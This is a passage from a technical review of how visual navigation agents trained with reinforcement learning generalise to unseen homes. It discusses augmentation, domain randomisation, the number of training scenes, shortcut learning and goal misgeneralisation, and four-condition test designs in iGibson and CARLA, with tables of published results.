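The paper's headline gain of 15.8 percentage points, which it writes as 15.8%, is the average of SECANT's leads over NetRand, the best earlier method: 17.6 points in the easy rooms and 13.9 in the hard ones. NetRand applies a fairly strong distortion during reinforcement learning itself, so this iGibson comparison comes closest to testing the two-stage idea. But SECANT also uses a wider mix of distortions, which may account for part of its lead.

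SECANT beat NetRand in all 20 rooms. If each of the seven buildings counts as one observation, the 95% interval for SECANT's average lead is about 12 to 21 points. The evidence for this lead is much firmer than the evidence for ReCoRe's lead over the Grounding DINO agent.

In the room-by-room results, PAD's score of 86% in Rs with the hard decoration looks wrong, because PAD scored between 9% and 36% in the other nine hard rooms and 21% in Rs with the easy decoration. Without that entry, PAD's average in the hard rooms would be 19.4%. The entry doesn't affect the 15.8-point gain, which is measured against NetRand.

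The low score for domain randomisation does not contradict the gains that Shen and colleagues found. Fan and colleagues randomised over a narrower range than the test covered, to imitate a designer who cannot foresee every home, and they trained in one room instead of eleven scenes.

Random cropping usually helps in reinforcement learning, but here it lowered success in the training room from 68.7% to 51.0%. It adds an 8-pixel border to the image and cuts it back to 168 by 168, which shifts the picture slightly. The reward in this task depends on how much of the image the lamp fills. Fan and colleagues explain that cropping can remove the lamp, so the agent is rewarded for something missing from its input. A ceiling lamp at the top edge of the view is especially likely to be cropped out. PointGoal agents don't have this problem because their reward depends on the robot's position.

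The iGibson expert trained on unaltered images because a student can rarely do better than its expert, and in the lamp task the expert without cropping was stronger. The same choice would have been poor for the cheetah, where a student with such an expert earned only 160. In the lamp task, the student kept most of its skill, with 64.0% in the training room against 68.7%, and lost only about 7 points more in the easy rooms.

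### Penalising a change of action

SECANT compares two networks on two versions of an image. In *Improving the Generalization of Visual Navigation Policies Using Invariance Regularization*, Aractingi, Dance and colleagues (2019) instead compared one network with itself. They used VizDoom, a simulator based on the video game Doom that has hundreds of surface textures, and found that agents could overfit even when trained in several environments at once.

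This is possible because ordinary rewards do not tell the network that two views show the same situation. It can learn one rule for brick corridors and another for wooden ones, and have no rule for tiles. Aractingi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encourages the policy to act the same way when only irrelevant details of the image change. In outline, such a loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D\big(\pi(o),\, \pi(o')\big)$$

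Here o and o′ are two views of the same spot with different surfaces, D measures how far apart the policy's action probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the policy drives forward with probability 0.8 between grey walls but 0.5 between brick walls, and otherwise turns. With the KL divergence as D, the penalty is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

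It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The method improved results in environments the agents had not trained in. Because the experiments focused on visual changes, they are better evidence about new textures than about new floor plans.

The penalty acts on actions, whereas ReCoRe's contrastive loss acts on the encoder's codes, so the penalty allows two codes to differ as long as they lead to the same action. A policy that always drives forward also has a penalty of zero, so too large a λ could reward an agent for ignoring its camera. SECANT avoids this problem because its student has to match a competent expert.

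A tester could apply the penalty in iGibson by rendering each view twice with different materials, much as WMC's replay does. The penalty would not help an agent that sees only depth.

### Moving obstacles and the 2021 iGibson Challenge

For depth agents, variety in training has to come from shapes and routes. Yokoyama and colleagues added simulated pedestrians to the training scenes. Each pedestrian walks back and forth between two random points at least 3 m apart, and the episode ends in failure if the robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrians' paths change every episode, so the agent cannot always repeat the same route between a given start and goal. The pedestrians also block parts of the view, which makes a floor plan harder to memorise.

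The team trained the agents in Habitat, a simulator much faster than iGibson, on scans of real homes. The PointGoal tests had no pedestrians and used seven held-out homes:

| Training scenes | No pedestrians | Six pedestrians | Best of four crowd sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 81.4% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| 4 | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| 8 | 87.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| 16 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
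| 32 | 90.8% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 72 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Yokoyama and colleagues conclude that pedestrians help most when there are few training scenes, since the gain was 3.5 points with eight scenes and 0.4 with 72. But those gains come from comparing the baseline with whichever crowd size scored best for each number of scenes, which tends to overstate the benefit of pedestrians. With six pedestrians throughout, the average gain was about 1.2 points, with no clear trend as the number of scenes increased.

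They also compared adding pedestrians with two image augmentations, using eight training scenes. Cutout, which blanks out a random rectangle of the image, reached 91.6% by itself, above 89.0% for six pedestrians. Random cropping reached 87.3%, slightly below 87.9% for no augmentation. Cropping and pedestrians together reached 91.5%, so the two seem to complement each other.

The ranking changed when the team moved the same agents, without further training, to interactive navigation in iGibson, where the robot may push small objects out of its way. Training with pedestrians raised success by about 11 percentage points over no augmentation, to a little over 61%, while cutout reached only 55.0%. Yokoyama and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that cutout teaches an agent to guess the hidden part of an image from its surroundings, and that those guesses fail when the agent moves from flawed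 scans to clean artificial rooms. The result shows that the best augmentation in held-out homes from one collection may not be the best in another.

For the 2021 iGibson Challenge, they trained an agent with 12 pedestrians in the eight iGibson scenes provided. It won the interactive track with a 31% success rate, against 27% for the runner-up, which used image augmentation. In the social track, where people walk through the scene, it had a 26% success rate, against 28% for the best entries. These results are weak evidence that training with pedestrians works better than image augmentation, because the top two interactive entries also differed in their rewards and training simulators.

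The low scores had other likely causes. The organisers told the team that 71% of interactive episodes across all entries failed because time ran out. The winning agent had also trained with all furniture fixed in place, so it had learned to drive around chairs it could have pushed.

### How success grows with the number of homes

The column without pedestrians in the table above also shows the effect of scene count alone, because every agent trained for 500 million steps and those with more scenes got no extra training. Failures fell from 25.1% with one scene to 5.2% with 72, or about 23% fewer failures for each doubling. The gain from eight scenes to 72 was 7 points, about twice the largest gain from any augmentation at eight scenes.

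*Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* introduced House3D, a simulator built from a large collection of artificial houses. It compared training in 20 houses with training in 200, with 50 more held out. Its main result is a gain of over 8% in unseen houses, but this came from combining several kinds of augmentation, including randomised surfaces and training on several tasks, so it does not show how much the extra houses contributed.

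The most careful recent measurement comes from real pavements. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, trained policies to imitate people who had steered small delivery-style robots over the internet. They trained 21 versions, varying the number of locations and the hours of driving from each, and tested them in four countries. Failures followed a power law in the number of training locations N:

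$$\text{failure rate} \propto N^{-0.229}$$

Each doubling of N cut failures by about 15%. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to have levelled off by two hours per location.

At that rate, halving the failures takes about 21 times as many locations, compared with six or seven times as many homes at the rate in the Habitat experiment. The two figures come from different robots, tasks and learning methods, so neither can predict an iGibson score. But both imply that a team with eight training scenes needs dozens more to halve its failures, and iGibson's own set has only fifteen scenes.

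Adding training locations does not always help. The policies trained in eight locations performed below the trend because that mix of locations left the robot spinning in circles on the Kenyan test route. The problem went away with more locations. A comparison of, say, four and eight training homes could easily mislead in the same way, so it is better to repeat it with different selections of homes.

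*LightNav-0* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that follow written directions. Using all of the training environments instead of an eighth of them helped more than the same increase in data alone. In *Image2Sim* (2026), success on this kind of task rose from 46.1% to 66.3% as the training set grew to 10 million samples, but scenes, routes and instructions all increased together, so their effects cannot be separated.

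### Number, realism or variety

If only the number of homes mattered, a program that generates endless houses would solve the problem. ProcTHOR is such a program, and it places rooms and furniture by fixed rules. Khanna, Mao and colleagues, in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, compared it with 211 artificial houses that people had designed, mostly as copies of real ones. They trained object navigation agents with colour cameras on each set and tested them in scans of real homes:

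| Training homes | Success in held-out real scans (HM3DSem) |
|---|---|
| 122 ProcTHOR houses | 9.3% |
| 10,000 ProcTHOR houses | 12.5% |
| 122 HSSD houses | 19.2% |
| 145 real scans from the same collection | 48.1% |

Replacing the 122 ProcTHOR houses with 122 HSSD houses added about 10 points, while using 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses added only about 3. The two sets of 122 houses had a similar spread of floor areas, so floor area does not explain the difference. But HSSD has 18,656 object models against ProcTHOR's 1,547, and its images and furniture arrangements are closer to those of real homes. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these advantages.

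"Realistic" here mostly means similar to the test homes. Agents trained on HSSD succeeded in only 9.6% of episodes in ProcTHOR houses, while agents trained on ProcTHOR succeeded in 31.5% of episodes in HSSD houses. ProcTHOR agents also reached 67.0% in iTHOR, an older set of rooms that uses the same object models as ProcTHOR. This supports the earlier concern that reused furniture makes iGibson's held-out homes easier than they look.

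The choice of artificial homes matters less if the agent can train in real scans afterwards. After that training, the HSSD and ProcTHOR agents scored 48.2% and 48.3%. *MetaScenes* (2025), which builds artificial replicas of real scans, found that training on the replicas alone gave the best results in held-out scenes. Adding ProcTHOR houses raised success only in the scenes used for training.

These comparisons do not show whether a fixed budget should go on new floor plans or on new furniture in old ones. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *NaviScale*, tested this with agents that build a map as they move and predict where the target might be. Such a predictor can train on maps alone, with no 3D scenes. The team took 24,000 floor plans from property listings and filled each room with the mapped contents of a scanned room of the same type. All the results below are for the same network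 in 20 held-out scans:

| Training maps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ProcTHOR houses | 55.2% |
| 80 real scans | 59.6% |
| 136 real scans from two collections | 61.9% |
| 24,000 real floor plans, each furnished eight ways | 64.3% |
| The same plans with room types assigned at random | 44.2% |

For a fixed number of maps, using more floor plans generally helped more than refurnishing the same ones. Neither going from 8 to 16 furnishings of each plan nor adding routes through the same homes improved performance. Lan and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. An agent can see most of its current room by turning around, but it has to drive to other rooms to see what is in them. Good guesses about unseen rooms therefore save more time than good guesses about the current one, and agents learn to make them from experience of many floor plans.

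The last row shows that variety alone is not enough. Training on 24,000 floor plans with beds in kitchens and ovens in bathrooms helped less than training on 80 real scans.

Furniture arrangement can matter even when the objects stay the same. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) generated houses using an image model to suggest typical furniture arrangements. They made a second set by moving the same furniture to random positions. Agents trained on 120 houses had a 35.6% success rate in real scans with the first set and 33.5% with the second. Blocked paths may explain part of this difference, because random placement often cut off part of the floor.

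Increasing the number of generated houses from 40 to 120 added less than 1 point. Only the part of this agent that chooses where to search next learned from the houses. The agent already succeeded in 29.7% of episodes with that part untrained, so extra houses could add little. The curves above are steeper for agents that learn to turn camera images directly into movements, as most iGibson agents do.

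The evidence suggests that these agents benefit more from training in many different floor plans with plausible contents than from more practice in the same few homes. In iGibson, the nearest source of such floor plans is the CubiCasa5K imports. Training agents on 8, 80 and 800 of them for the same number of steps, then testing each agent in the original fifteen scenes, would show how performance in iGibson changes with the number of training homes.

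## Why a high score in the training scene can mislead

More floor plans help partly because they make it harder for an agent to succeed by using shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in one scene but not elsewhere. In a single scene, a policy that relies on shortcuts can earn the same training score as one that doesn't.

### How different policies earn the same reward

Take an invented robot with two inputs, the free distance ahead (d) and the brightness of the floor (c), both scaled from 0 to 1. In its training scene, the floor gets darker towards the walls in such a way that c always equals d. The policy sets the robot's speed v with a weight α:

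$$v = \alpha d + (1-\alpha)\,c$$

The robot relies only on free space when α = 1 and only on the floor when α = 0. Since c equals d in this scene, v equals d for every value of α. All these policies drive identically and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them during training.

If the robot moves to a home where the whole floor is bright, c is always 1. Close to a wall, at d = 0.2, the policy with α = 1 slows to 0.2, the policy with α = 0.5 approaches the wall at 0.6, and the policy with α = 0 drives into it at full speed.

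Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a more general version of this problem. They kept the task fixed and added irrelevant numbers to the agent's input that followed a different pattern in each level. With only one training level, many policies were equally good. In a simplified one-step version, they proved that ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the dependence on the irrelevant numbers. The generalisation gap grew with the amount of irrelevant input, which is a concern for camera images, but it was smaller for deeper and wider networks.

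The same team found an example in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the reward is for moving to the right. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the target training reward of 5,000, because the display changed as the agent progressed through the level. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward in unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

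### A planted link between rooms and wall colours

Nobody knows in advance which cues an agent will pick up in ordinary homes, so Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024), in *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, added a known cue to 20 ProcTHOR houses. Each house had a kitchen with red walls, a bedroom with green walls and a living room with blue walls. They also gave all objects of one kind the same appearance and removed the windows and wall decorations, so that wall colour was the only aspect of appearance that would change in the test.

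The EmbCLIP agent used a frozen encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The agent had to find nine kinds of object, three for each room type, such as a fridge in the kitchen or a bed in the bedroom. The researchers tested it in five new layouts, with 1,080 episodes for each test condition.

The agent succeeded in 68% of episodes with the familiar colours, and its SPL was 0.39. When the researchers changed only the wall colour in the room containing the target, success fell to 30% and SPL to 0.13. The layouts and objects stayed the same, so the new wall colour caused the drop.

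The agent's routes suggest that it had learned to find a room by its colour. In some episodes, a different room had the learned colour. When the living room was green and the bedroom was not, for example, an agent looking for the bed tended to go straight to the living room, search there and give up. When no room had the learned colour, it explored much more of the house. It usually failed in both cases, but the episodes with a misleading room were shorter. Confusion over unfamiliar colours would not explain this behaviour.

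The agent scored 68% in the five layouts even though it had never seen them. A test in new homes can therefore miss a shortcut if the shortcut also works in those homes. The same could happen in iGibson, where the test homes reuse furniture models from the training homes and some come from the same buildings as the training homes.

We can infer little about iGibson itself from the size of the drop, because the planted link between room type and wall colour had no exceptions and the training set was deliberately small. In real homes the two are only loosely related, so an agent would gain less from relying on colour.

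### Variety that breaks the link

Whether more training homes remove a shortcut depends on what varies between them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked this out for training data that combines two separately collected sets. Suppose the two sets have no values in common, either for a relevant factor such as the target's position or for an irrelevant one such as wall colour. Within each set, the two factors are independent. The strength of the link between them in the combined data is then

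$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

The link ranges from 0, where wall colour gives no information about the target's position, to 1, where wall colour determines the position. C measures the variety within the sets and is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of wall colour and target position in both sets. If each of two homes has one wall colour and one target position, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common colours and positions in each home, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the link falls to 0.33. With sixteen of each, the link is 0.20.

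Overlap between the homes' sets of colours also helps, because the robot can't use a colour that appears in both homes to tell which one it is in. Material randomisation in iGibson can create this overlap by using the same pool of materials in every scene. Xing and colleagues studied policies that imitate recorded robot movements, but the argument about the data also applies to reinforcement learning.

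Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a little variety can be enough if it is the right kind. They trained an agent on thousands of program-generated levels of the game CoinRun, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin in the test, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Varying the layouts had not prevented this, because the coin was always in the same place. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

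It is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated a simpler version of the experiment with 100 random seeds. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line, although their training differed only in the seed. In a newer maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), shape tended to matter more than colour. A tester should therefore expect agents trained from different seeds to fail in different ways, even when their training scores are the same.

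### A contrastive loss guided by LiDAR

The clearest evidence from iGibson comes from Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues, who trained policies on several frozen encoders in one scene and tested them in seven others. Their main aim was to present their own encoder, which ignores a scene's appearance.

The training images came from replaying the recorded drives of an agent that knew the exact geometry and used no camera. The replays took place in warehouse environments with identical geometry but different appearances, including versions with the background or floor removed. Each environment had 20 arrangements of ten obstacles, drawn from 126 object models. Two images of the same spot with different surfaces form a positive pair, and all other images in the batch are negatives.

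To decide how strongly the loss should push two negatives apart, Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues compare the LiDAR readings a and b that belong to the two images:

$$\text{sim} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - b_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

The weight w is 1 for laser beams within the camera's field of view and falls to 0.1 for beams outside it. The similarity is 0.9 if all the scaled readings differ by 0.1, and 0.2 if they all differ by 0.8.

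This similarity sets the temperature τ, a number that divides the match between two codes before the loss uses it. For negatives, the published settings give

$$\tau = 0.1 + 9.9 \times \text{sim}$$

The loss pushes a negative's code away less strongly when the temperature is higher. Suppose an image has two negatives whose codes both have a match score of 0.8 with its own. One shows a space of nearly the same shape (similarity 0.9, temperature 9.0) and the other shows a very different space (similarity 0.2, temperature 2.1). The loss pushes the second code away almost six times as hard as the first. Images therefore tend to keep similar codes when the free space around the robot is similar.

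The team then froze the encoder and trained a small policy network in another environment, Photo-studio. They changed scenes deliberately, because the encoder may have learned to detect a feature that marks free space only in the warehouses, such as a stripe along the edge of their floors. In Photo-studio that feature no longer predicts which actions earn rewards, so using it would not help the policy earn them. With the other settings unchanged and no LiDAR guidance, training the policy in a different scene raised average success in the new scenes from 50.2% to 59.9%. Adding the LiDAR guidance raised it to 63.6%.

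The 3.7-point gain from LiDAR is small compared with the variation between the five seeds, so most of the method's advantage may come from the replayed scenes and the change of scene. Changing scenes also can't remove every shortcut, because the policy still trains in a single environment and can learn cues that work only in Photo-studio if the encoder passes them on.

### Scores of twelve methods

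Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues compared their encoder with several others. MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and DINOv2 learned general visual features from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. SimCLR, which the team trained on their own iGibson images, is a standard contrastive method that uses two altered copies of the same image as a positive pair. CRL is a contrastive encoder made for navigation. For two further versions, the team kept the SimCLR encoder but trained the policy in additional environments, a form of domain randomisation.

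In the first test, the team replaced the floor and background of the training scene with two plain colours. The other tests used the seven new scenes, first with plain floors and then with textured ones. An episode ended when the robot reached the goal or hit something. The success rates below are averages over five seeds, with 100 episodes per environment:

| Encoder | Training scene | Training scene, recoloured | New scenes, plain floors | New scenes, textured floors |
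|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 93.4% | 37.2% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| CLIP, ResNet version | 92.8% | 38.8% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| MAE, trained further on the iGibson images | 90.8% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| CRL | 88.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.4% | 44.4% | 25.4% | 5.3% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 87.2% | 52.0% | 24.1% | 6.9% |
| Autoencoder | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| LiDAR-guided encoder | 83.8% | 82.6% | 77.7% | 49.4% |
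| SimCLR | 82.2% | 39.4% | 51.1% | 45.7% |
| DINOv2 | 82.0% | 42.8% | 37.4% | 15.2% |
| SimCLR, policy also trained in three reserved environments | 77.4% | 28.2% | 52.5% | 42.2% |
| SimCLR, policy also trained in the encoder's environments | 76.2% | 45.0% | 44.9% | 30.0% |

MAE had the highest score in the training scene but came ninth on textured floors. The LiDAR-guided encoder was eighth in the training scene but first in every other column. DINOv2 and SimCLR had nearly the same training score, but on textured floors SimCLR succeeded three times as often.

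Recolouring the training scene was enough to reveal most of the weak policies, even though the walls and obstacles kept their shape. SimCLR scored 39.4% in its recoloured training scene and 51.1% in new scenes with plain floors, so familiar geometry evidently helped little once the scene's appearance had changed.

The LiDAR-guided encoder beats SimCLR by about 27 points on plain floors, far more than variation between seeds would explain. On textured floors it leads by only 3.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is more than 11 points for both methods, so the two are effectively level. Because the textured condition also changed the lighting and reflections, floor texture may not be the only cause of the low scores.

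An encoder can also score well on stored images and still fail when a policy uses it to drive somewhere new. Before training any policies, the team checked how well each encoder's codes predict the right action, by averaging the actions that belong to the ten most similar codes. The MAE encoder with further training on iGibson images had very low errors on this check, but its policy reached 0.4% of its goals after the recolouring. The team suggests that the encoder had fitted local details of the data set.

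### Training score against held-out score

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. With d as the difference between a method's two ranks, the correlation between the first and last columns over all 12 methods is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 458}{12 \times 143} \approx -0.60$$

Methods with higher training scores therefore tended to do worse on textured floors. This is a good reason not to pick an encoder by its training score, but it does not make a low training score a good sign.

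The correlation depends heavily on which methods are in the table. The four methods that score best on textured floors all use contrastive encoders trained on the team's iGibson images, and all four have training scores of 84% or less. So the result largely reflects a difference between two groups of encoders. The two SimCLR versions with extra environments were also trained under different conditions from the rest. Without them, the correlation across the remaining ten methods is −0.47. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in six.

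The order of the training scores is uncertain because the scores span only 17 points and the score of CLIP's ResNet version has a standard deviation of more than 11 points across seeds.

Across the eight types of agent that Srivastava and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between success in the training house and success after a full change of appearance was only about 0.1. An agent with a frozen MAE encoder and one with DINOv2 each succeeded in 92% of episodes in the training house. After the change, the MAE agent succeeded in 26% and the DINOv2 agent in 66%.

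*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data across a wide range of image classifiers. The correlation was weaker for some data sets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) found that, on the tissue images, models with higher accuracy on familiar data could do worse on unfamiliar data. The same happened, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets.

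Their explanation also fits navigation. If the new homes differ only mildly from the training homes, whatever makes an agent better in one set usually makes it better in the other, so the training and held-out scores are positively correlated. If a cue works in training but misleads the agent elsewhere, relying on it raises the training score and lowers the held-out score. If several cues work equally well in training but differ in how well they transfer, the training score predicts very little about the held-out score. A tester who does not know which case applies has to measure the held-out score.

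### Why domain randomisation lowered the score

Adding domain randomisation to the LiDAR-guided method lowered average success in the new scenes from 63.6% to 54.3%, even though varying the training scenes should weaken shortcuts. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues argue that the policy overfitted to constant colours, because the randomised training environments had floors in various plain colours but no textured floors.

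The absence of textured floors in training can explain why randomisation didn't help, but it can't by itself explain why randomisation did harm, because the policy without randomisation was also trained without them. A likely reason is that varying the colours made the policy more likely to learn a shortcut. If the floor is grey in one scene and green in the next, a rule about grey floors stops working, but the rule "an evenly coloured area is free space" works in both scenes and fails on tiles or wood grain.

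The results for the two SimCLR versions partly support this explanation. Training the policy in the encoder's environments as well lowered success by 6 points on plain floors and 16 on textured ones. Training it in the three reserved environments instead raised success by 1 point on plain floors and lowered it by 3 on textured ones. Both versions did relatively worse on textured floors, as the explanation predicts, but it does not account for the 6-point drop on plain floors. The policy may have learned less about each scene because it had to divide its practice among several.

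(The paper's text gives 47.4% as the average for the version with the encoder's environments. Its table gives 37.5% for that version, and 47.4% for the one with the reserved environments.)

The main method's 9-point drop is also uncertain, because with five seeds per condition and the reported variation between seeds, its 95% margin of error is about 10 points. The firmer conclusion is that this type of randomisation did not produce the hoped-for improvement.

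In other experiments, randomisation has worked well when it covered the kind of change in the test. The lamp agent of Shen and colleagues gained about 8 points from swapping realistic materials such as wood and metal, which the held-out textures probably resembled. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) tested camera-based policies for a humanoid robot in unseen simulated conditions. Success rates on the parts of the task were 5–20% when all training objects were plain grey, and 81–86% with the full range of textures and lighting. Using a tenth of the textures worked nearly as well as using all of them, but varying only solid colours was less effective.

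Broader randomisation sometimes reduces performance. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found this for several combinations of task and algorithm when it varied the physics of simulated tasks instead of their appearance. More variation makes the task harder to learn and leaves less practice for each condition.

For an iGibson test, a practical first step is to list how the expected homes differ from the training scenes, for example in floor pattern, lighting and furniture shape, and check that randomisation includes some variation in each. One could also easily test the explanation above for the lower score by adding a few textured floors to the randomised training and keeping other textures for the test. If flat colour was the problem, most of the loss should disappear.

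### The use of a training score

An agent has to learn the task before it can perform it anywhere else, so testers still need the training score. None of the 12 methods did better in any changed condition than in the training scene. A policy that reaches 20% of its goals in the training scene is unlikely to reach 70% in harder, unfamiliar ones.

The training score is also needed to interpret relative drops. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), one encoder kept a larger share of its original performance than the proposed method under some changes of lighting and clutter, but it had started from a much lower success rate and still completed fewer tasks.

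Choosing the agent with the highest training score can still mean rejecting one that does better when a room's colour is new. Hoftijzer and colleagues tried to remove the wall-colour shortcut by using CLIP's text encoder to shift the image codes between "red wall", "green wall" and "blue wall" during training. With the familiar colours, the altered agent succeeded in 39% of episodes, compared with 45% for a similar agent without the change. (Both figures come from a different version of EmbCLIP than the 68% above.) When the target room had a new colour, the altered agent succeeded in 30% of episodes and the unaltered one in 14%. The method required the researchers to know the shortcut in advance.

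The training score therefore makes sense as a minimum requirement. A tester might set aside any agent that succeeds in fewer than 75% of episodes in its training scene and rank the rest by their scores in held-out homes. All 12 methods in the table would meet this requirement, yet their success rates on textured floors range from 0.6% to 49.4%.

The same applies to checkpoints from one training run. In their experiments on tissue images, Teney and colleagues found signs that accuracy on unfamiliar data can start to fall while accuracy on familiar data is still rising. This is another reason to choose checkpoints by their scores in separate validation homes.

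## Finding out which change made the agent fail

A held-out score shows which agent copes best with new homes, but not how to improve the others. In the colour-camera tests of Shen and colleagues and of Poudel and colleagues, the homes and the textures changed together. An agent that reaches 30% of its goals in such a test may need training on more floor plans, more materials, or both.

### Four tests instead of one

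A tester can separate the two causes by running the same frozen policy under four conditions, which combine known or new scenes with known or new textures. The success rates below are invented:

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenes, known textures | 85% | 85% |
| Known scenes, new textures | 70% | 80% |
| New scenes, known textures | 65% | 35% |
| New scenes, new textures | 30% | 30% |

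The usual test covers only the last row, where both agents look equally good. Agent B loses 50 points in new scenes and 5 with new textures, so it mainly needs training on more floor plans. Agent A loses 20 points in new scenes and 15 with new textures, but 55 when both change.

The part of a loss that the two separate losses do not explain is the interaction:

$$I = s_{\text{both new}} - s_{\text{new scenes}} - s_{\text{new textures}} + s_{\text{both known}}$$

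For agent A this is 30 − 65 − 70 + 85 = −20 points, and for agent B it is zero. A negative interaction could arise if agent A has two ways of getting around. It can still follow memorised routes in a familiar home that has been repainted, and it can still recognise free floor in a new home with familiar flooring, but neither method works when both the home and the textures are new.

An interaction is harder to measure than a single score because it combines the errors of four scores. With 100 episodes per condition, random variation between episodes alone gives agent A's interaction a 95% margin of error of about ±17 points. With 400, the margin is about ±9 points. Differences between homes and between training seeds add further uncertainty.

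### The same design in a driving simulator

Driving researchers have used this design since Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced a simulator with one town for training and another for testing, and with separate sets of weather conditions for each. They compared a modular system, which has separate parts for perception, planning and control, with a network that imitates human drivers. These are the success rates on the easiest task, driving straight ahead, and on driving to any destination without traffic:

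| System and task | Both known | New town | New weather | Both new | Both new, if losses simply added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, straight | 98% | 92% | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Imitation, straight | 95% | 97% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Modular, any destination | 80% | 24% | 94% | 47% | 38% |
| Imitation, any destination | 86% | 40% | 84% | 44% | 38% |

The modular system drove straight almost perfectly after either change alone but failed half the time after both. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that its perception part broke down in complex weather in an unfamiliar town, and that the rest of the system could not drive without it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop, because *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists 50 episodes for this condition, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

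On the harder task, the interaction is slightly positive for both systems, so an interaction measured on short, easy routes may not hold on long ones.

New weather alone did little harm, but a new town cut success on the harder task by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. This fits an early maze experiment in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018), where agents trained with random textures did about equally well in tests with and without them. A large loss in one condition is therefore often a sign that training didn't vary that condition, and better training can remove the loss. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists a 2019 agent that completed 99% or 100% of its episodes in every combination of town and weather.

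CARLA's second town has its own textures and 3D models as well as a new street plan, so an agent's failure there could come from any of these changes. The same problem arises in iGibson unless the tester takes steps to avoid it.

### Setting up the four conditions in iGibson

A new iGibson home has its own default materials, some of which the agent may never have seen. The tester therefore needs to choose the materials for both groups of scenes, drawing from the training pool in the "known" conditions and from the held-out pool in the "new" conditions. If the agent trained without randomisation, the training pool is the set of materials in its training scenes.

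Stanford's documentation describes a single function that randomises the material, the texture and the dynamic properties of a scene's objects. The tester should keep the dynamic properties fixed so that only the objects' appearance changes.

iGibson has separate switches for textures and object models, so a tester can change one without the other. Stanford warns that randomly chosen furniture models may collide or prevent a cupboard from opening, and supplies ten checked sets of models for each scene. Using the same set in both texture conditions keeps the obstacles identical and allows the same start and goal positions, which makes the comparison between textures much more precise.

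The effect of a new home is harder to isolate than the effect of new textures. A tester can change the textures in one home and compare the results before and after, but a new home may simply be more difficult than the known ones. ReCoRe's 26.5% in Ihlen_1_int shows how much a home's difficulty can affect the result. One remedy is to train a second agent with the two groups of scenes swapped and average the results, so that every home counts once as known and once as new. This doubles the training time. A tester with less computing power can at least match the two groups on route length.

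### One change at a time in five houses

Srivastava and colleagues examined the texture part of this design in much more detail. They trained object navigation agents in five ProcTHOR houses, then altered one aspect of each house's appearance while keeping the floor plan, object positions, goal and start positions the same. Each agent trained in a single house to find one object, which was a bed in three houses, a fridge in one and a television in the other. An episode succeeded once the goal object was visible and within 1.5 m.

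The team varied six factors:

- the surfaces of walls, floors and ceilings
- the lighting
- the sky
- the goal object
- the other objects
- clutter, meaning two to eight small items on existing furniture

For a new object, they used a different model of the same type. They replaced the goal only in the four houses where a model with the same footprint was available.

Every altered house in the main tests had to pass three checks. The robot had to be able to reach exactly the same floor positions as before the change, every starting position used in the tests had to remain reachable, and the number of goal objects had to stay the same. The team loaded the simulator three separate times and repeated the checks each time, in case its behavior varied between loads.

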